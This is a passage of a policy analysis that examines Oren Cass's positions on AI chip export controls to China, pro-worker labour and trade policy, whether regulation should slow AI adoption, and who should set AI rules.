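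Chinese developers' progress does not necessarily mean that controls don't work. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) argues that the controls leak and that American chips have helped those developers catch up. American Compass makes a similar point, citing a count in which only two of 22 notable Chinese models were reportedly trained on Chinese chips. Chinese companies can also train their models on the outputs of American ones, which no chip ban can prevent.

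The quality of the best model is also an incomplete test of Cass's claim, because he emphasised inference. A country may have an excellent model and still lack the chips to run it for millions of users. American Compass gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose market share collapsed after it ran short of H20s, even though its models were cheap. The small gap between Chinese and American models weakens the military part of his case more, because a government that is short of chips can reserve them for its armed forces, which would then have models nearly as good as America's.

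### From the GAIN AI Act to the AI OVERWATCH Act

In September 2025, Cass and Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked senators to keep the GAIN AI Act in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill to which members attach other measures because Congress always passes it. Under the GAIN AI Act, chip companies would have had to fill American orders before selling advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern" (MacKenzie, *ARI, American Compass Urge Senate to Keep GAIN AI Act in NDAA*). Carson and Cass (2025) called this a "measured" solution in *Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*. Cass also signed a second letter with former national security officials (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*).

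Microsoft and Amazon had commercial reasons to back the bill, as they did, because both buy large numbers of chips and compete with Chinese cloud companies. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argued that the bill would revive key features of a Biden rule that Trump had scrapped as harmful to chipmakers. The Senate included the measure in its version of the defence bill, but the White House successfully lobbied against it.

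The GAIN AI Act would have let companies sell chips to China once they had served American customers, so it was milder than the denial policy Cass urged in January. The AI OVERWATCH Act is closer to what he wants. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it on 21 January 2026, a week after his testimony, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026). In July Senator Jim Banks, who had also led the GAIN AI Act, got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's next defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

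Pressure for tighter rules grew in the autumn, after the alleged Chinese intelligence operation against Nvidia's Jensen Huang became public. He denied giving confidential information to Alice Huang, a suspected spy and former Megaspeed executive (CBS News, *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*, 2026). In November the Commerce Department issued a rule that aims to stop China from using American chips through data centres in other countries, according to *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026). In *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, Castro (2026) warned against going much further and preferred targeted enforcement, because sweeping restrictions could weaken American chip companies and help Chinese ones.

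On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other export-control bills to the defence package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, although Congress still had to vote on the package. The act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. It would not cover the H200, the chip Cass went to Congress about, because the H200 is a generation older. The government still licenses that chip case by case.

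### An ordinary technology and a historic mistake

Cass puts AI in the same class as electricity and the computer, yet he told the committee that giving away America's lead would be an error of "world-historical proportions". These views can seem inconsistent. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* links the strictest chip controls to the belief that AI is heading towards superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of humans. Cass doubts that AI is heading there but still wants the strict controls.

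He can hold both views because a technology can change the balance of power without being unprecedented. Weakness in computing held back Soviet industry and weapons, and Western governments restricted computer exports to the Soviet Union during the Cold War for much the same reasons that Cass gives. He told the committee that AI is an "enabling technology" that could improve American materials, automation and manufacturing. If AI does for industry what electricity did, he cares a great deal which country has more of it.

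The history of electricity also suggests that an early lead is not enough. British scientists did much of the early work, but the United States and Germany built larger electrical industries. A chip ban can't make American factories adopt AI, and Cass himself thinks new technology is hard to install.

Timing is a bigger problem for Cass. If AI takes decades to spread, China has decades to build its own chips before most of the benefits arrive, and any H200s it buys now will be obsolete long before then. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, avoided this problem in his opening remarks by arguing that AI helps to improve AI, so "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). But that argument is close to the view that AI is a break with the past, which Cass rejects.

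Without it, he needs the American lead in chips to last for decades, and that depends mainly on keeping chipmaking machines from China. American Compass wants to ban those sales too. It notes that China bought 70% of the older type of lithography machine sold in 2024 by ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the field. Permanently losing the lead in chipmaking could justify Cass's phrase, but licensing H200 sales is a much smaller mistake. This problem affects his military argument less, because an army can use new chips without waiting for the rest of the economy.

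## What does Cass want from companies and government at home?

Cass wants Congress to forbid a particular sale of chips, but very little of his domestic programme is that specific to AI. It consists of trade, labour and investment policies that should make it profitable to employ Americans and raise their output, whatever technology comes along. He told Bateman that anyone who wants a big profit in America should "have to do it employing Americans".

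Much of Cass's programme predates ChatGPT. In *If the robots are coming for your jobs, it’s to help you*, Cass (2018) argued that lax trade and immigration policy had encouraged businesses to look for cheap labour abroad, or bring it in, instead of making their existing workers more productive. His 2025 essay *Two Cheers for Automation* makes the same complaint and proposes remedies for it. This continuity fits his belief that AI is another general purpose technology, but it also means some of the remedies suit factories better than offices.

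### Making workers scarce

A company that needs more labour can move work overseas, bring in cheaper foreign workers, or get more from the Americans it could hire. Cass wants tariffs to discourage offshoring and immigration enforcement to restrict the supply of cheap foreign workers. He welcomes the "worker shortages" that follow, because employers then have to offer better jobs, train people and buy machines. One of his examples is farming, where employers have less reason to mechanise if they can hire workers on H-2A seasonal visas. America had under 50,000 of these workers in 2005, but by 2023 it had over 300,000.

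In 1964, Congress tried something similar when it ended the bracero programme, which had brought in Mexican farm workers. Tomato growers, short of workers, soon switched to mechanical harvesters, as Cass would predict. But farm wages rose no faster in the states that had relied on braceros than in other states.

In offices the same pressure could backfire. An accounts department that is short of juniors can now buy AI software instead of training them. Tariffs on goods don't help either, because they don't stop a bank from automating its paperwork. Beginners in such jobs have lost the most so far, but the essay gives only one sentence to the remedy that fits them best, which is for government to directly subsidise employers who take on inexperienced workers and put them on promising career paths.

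One reason for such a subsidy comes from the 2025 discussion that Cass chaired. In Cass and colleagues, Jack Clark of Anthropic says that work will increasingly depend on how well people can describe and delegate tasks, a skill that usually takes years on the job to learn and is hard to teach newcomers. Each firm can save money by leaving that training to its competitors, but all will need experienced staff in ten years. A subsidy would pay a firm for training that might benefit someone else. Cass doesn't say how large it should be, or how to avoid paying employers for people they would have hired anyway.

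Cass wants employment law to rule out what he calls "low road" strategies, in which a firm keeps costs down by relying on workers it can easily exploit. Child labour laws did much the same in the textile mills.

### When cutting staff becomes the goal

Cass thinks financialization pushes American companies to use higher productivity to cut jobs. By financialization he means that managers and shareholders treat a firm as an asset that generates cash and lose sight of it as an organisation of people that creates value. As a result, he writes in the essay, reducing headcount has become "an end in itself". His examples come from a Wall Street Journal report on chief executives proud of shrinking their workforces. Wells Fargo celebrated 20 straight quarters of falling employment, and Verizon's chief executive said being very good on headcount meant "it's going down all the time".

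In these examples, executives boast about cuts that they might once have been embarrassed to announce. But a firm that cared only about ordinary profit would also cut jobs to save money, so to show that companies are cutting for the sake of cutting, Cass would need examples of companies that cut more than was good for their business. Wells Fargo is also an awkward example, because the Federal Reserve had capped its assets for nearly all of that period after its fake-accounts scandal, and a bank that can't grow has to look for profit in lower costs.

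Cass's other argument starts from Adam Smith's assumption that when profits are nearly equal, owners will prefer the investment that employs the most people in their own country. Cass says the "invisible hand" serves the public only under that condition. If the most profitable strategy is to employ as few people as possible, he argues, nobody should expect capitalism to deliver prosperity. AI makes this problem more pressing if it makes employing fewer people profitable in more kinds of work.

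Cass says policy should discourage unproductive activity, but the essay proposes no tax or rule aimed at shareholders. It begins with an appeal to business leaders and investors to think about long-term growth again, which seems optimistic because he believes they respond strongly to incentives.

### A say over new tools

Cass wants worker organisations to bargain over pay and to influence how employers use new technology. He argues that if workers had this power, developers would have a stronger reason to ask how a product will serve the people who use it, and would make "very different decisions" about what to create and sell.

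In the discussion, Cass presented the position of Sean O'Brien, the Teamsters president, that workers should be able to demand a part in the conversation and a share of the gains in return for supporting a new technology. Cass asked when such power does good and when it does harm. Chris Griswold, the policy director of American Compass, conceded that unions have sometimes hindered progress, but said that worker power and new technology reinforced each other after the Second World War. Griswold cited research suggesting that workers on company boards push their firms to make larger and smarter investments.

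Unions, however, mostly represent people who already have jobs. A union might accept new software in return for a promise of no layoffs, and the employer could then shrink by not replacing people who leave. That would protect existing staff but hurt the 22-year-olds the company no longer hires. The payroll data already show this pattern, so bargaining could protect most of the workforce and still miss the group that most needs help.

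This part of the programme has support on the left. The Economic Policy Institute (2026), a think tank with close ties to unions, also calls greater bargaining power the best "AI policy" for workers. It describes its alarm about AI as pretty low.

### Can government steer technology towards workers?

Free-market economists object to much of this. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Cass's claims that manufacturing offers stable employment and strong productivity growth contradict each other. As countries automate and grow richer, people spend relatively more on services and industry's share of jobs falls. Cass could reply, as with the widgets, that American factories can grow by replacing imports. But there are only so many imports to replace. If replacing them raised factories' output by 40% while productivity grew by 3% a year, the factories would be back to their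 original number of workers in less than twelve years.

Another objection is to using policy to favour "pro-worker" AI. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson support such a policy. At a Hamilton Project event, they defined pro-worker technologies as those that expand human capabilities and make workers' expertise more valuable. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) replies, following the economist Joshua Gans, that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. Universal schooling helped millions of workers but reduced the extra pay of those who already had an education, so even schooling has mixed effects by this definition. The post adds that planners can't predict what a technology will do. Cash machines were expected to replace bank tellers, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer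 service. The post also questions what market failure the government would be fixing.

Most of the post's argument does not apply to Cass, who is not its target. His main policy tools change what is profitable for employers but let them choose the technology, so officials don't have to predict which AI products will help workers. Matt Sigelman, the labour-market analyst, gave him some support in the discussion by saying that employers have more control than AI companies over how AI affects a job. Training also involves the kind of market failure AEI asks for, and AEI accepts public investment in it.

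I think this reply works for tariffs, labour law and training subsidies, whatever their other drawbacks, but not for industrial policy. Cass wants government to support investment in developing and deploying new technologies, so someone has to decide which ones to fund.

### Should regulation ever slow AI down?

Cass noted that some economists now think globalisation should have been more gradual. He then asked Clark, Sigelman and Griswold whether, if AI spread very rapidly and displaced large numbers of workers, it would "ever be a good idea to use regulation to slow that".

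Clark first wanted better data on each occupation, so that society could decide where to slow AI adoption and where to speed it up. He thought highly trained programmers could move to other work or become much more capable with AI, but was less sure about copywriters. He feared that each new rule slowing adoption would become entangled with other regulations until nobody could undo them, as happened with nuclear power. Clark co-founded a company that such rules would restrain, though he also said that government might consider taxing automation if AI began to earn huge revenues with almost no human labour.

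Sigelman was more firmly opposed. He said that people who want to slow AI imagine a machine that takes a worker's whole job, while AI automates tasks. He also argued that slower adoption would put American industry and its workers at a disadvantage, since China had produced DeepSeek not long after ChatGPT came out. He suggested long-term wage insurance to replace some of the income people lose when they have to take worse-paid jobs, but admitted that it had no track record. Griswold doubted that compensation could ever be enough, because it ignores the dignity people get from productive work, and he returned to giving workers a voice.

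Sigelman's point about China is strongest for industries that compete with foreign firms. If the government phased in driverless trucks over ten years, American freight would cost more than it otherwise might, but no Chinese company could take over deliveries in Ohio.

Cass didn't say whom he agreed with. He replied "instead of regulation, then" and turned to worker power, so his question is poor evidence that he wants a slowdown. He also asked, without taking a position, whether AI companies should design their products as far as possible to assist workers instead of replacing them. His assertions point towards faster adoption. *Two Cheers for Automation* calls opposition to progress self-defeating and says slow adoption is doing American workers "no favors". But his confidence depends on AI spreading slowly. If it spread quickly, his own account of globalisation would be an argument for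 slowing it down.

### Who should make the rules?

In his January 2026 testimony, Cass told Congress that under the Constitution "the people's representatives, not multinational corporations" set national policy. He accepted that companies may petition the government, however unwise their ideas, but complained that executives who put short-term profit ahead of the national interest seemed to have reshaped policy. He singled out Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had said that "China hawk" should be a badge of shame.

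Cass has clearly objected to corporate influence over government, but his testimony was about who decides whether Nvidia can sell chips to China, not whether AI companies can regulate themselves. Self-regulation usually means that a company sets its own rules for testing or releasing a model, which it can do without dictating national policy. His reasoning partly carries over, since an AI developer under pressure to make money has the same motive to put profit first, but that he distrusts self-regulation is an inference from his principles. His essay on automation asks business leaders to change their own behaviour as well as asking for new laws.

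Littlejohn (2026), Cass's colleague at American Compass, writes in *Age-Gating for Contract, not Content* that companies that want to police themselves must first show a real interest in doing so. Children who open an online account agree to terms of service, which he regards as a contract in which they exchange their data for the service. Because the law has long let minors back out of contracts, he wants parents to approve each one. He wants Congress to pass the App Store Accountability Act, which would make Apple and Google link a minor's account to a parent's and get the parent's consent for every download. He rejects a rival bill that the two companies support, because it relies on voluntary measures and accepts whatever age a child types in.

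His concerns include sexually explicit AI companions and chatbots that coach children towards suicide. Parental consent at the app store only partly addresses these, because a parent may approve a chatbot for homework and never learn that the child confides in it. Littlejohn accepts that the bill won't solve every online harm. He also wants to raise the age at which children can consent to data collection from 13 to at least 16, and to extend the rules to AI systems that train on children's data.

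Cass himself takes no position on children's chatbots, data centres, catastrophic risk or federal preemption in his automation essay, his testimony, the discussion with Clark or the interview with Bateman. He questioned Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about human extinction, but as a sceptic testing their case.

### Does competition with China rule out safeguards?

This argument has mattered most in the debate over federal preemption of state AI laws. An early proposal in Congress would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws without replacing them with federal rules (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Senate rejected it in July 2025. That November, Trump called for a single federal standard so that "nobody will ever be able to compete with America", and asked Republicans to put it in the annual defence bill or pass it separately (Reason, 2025). A leaked draft executive order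 would have set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and Trump signed a version of it in December.

Cass appears to have said nothing publicly about federal preemption of state AI laws. His principle about elected representatives doesn't settle the question, because state legislators and the members of Congress who could override them are all elected.

Some conservatives reject the argument based on competition with China. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* says that preemption without federal standards would let companies escape accountability and make America less competitive, because winning depends on getting people to use AI as well as inventing it first, and public distrust could slow adoption.

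Cass's case on chips also weakens the argument that regulating AI would let China catch up, though he hasn't drawn this conclusion himself. If America has five times China's computing power and keeps the best chips from China, it has room for some caution. Its lead in models is smaller, with the best Chinese ones only a few months behind. America could therefore lose its lead by halting development for a long time, but not by asking parents to approve a child's chatbot account.
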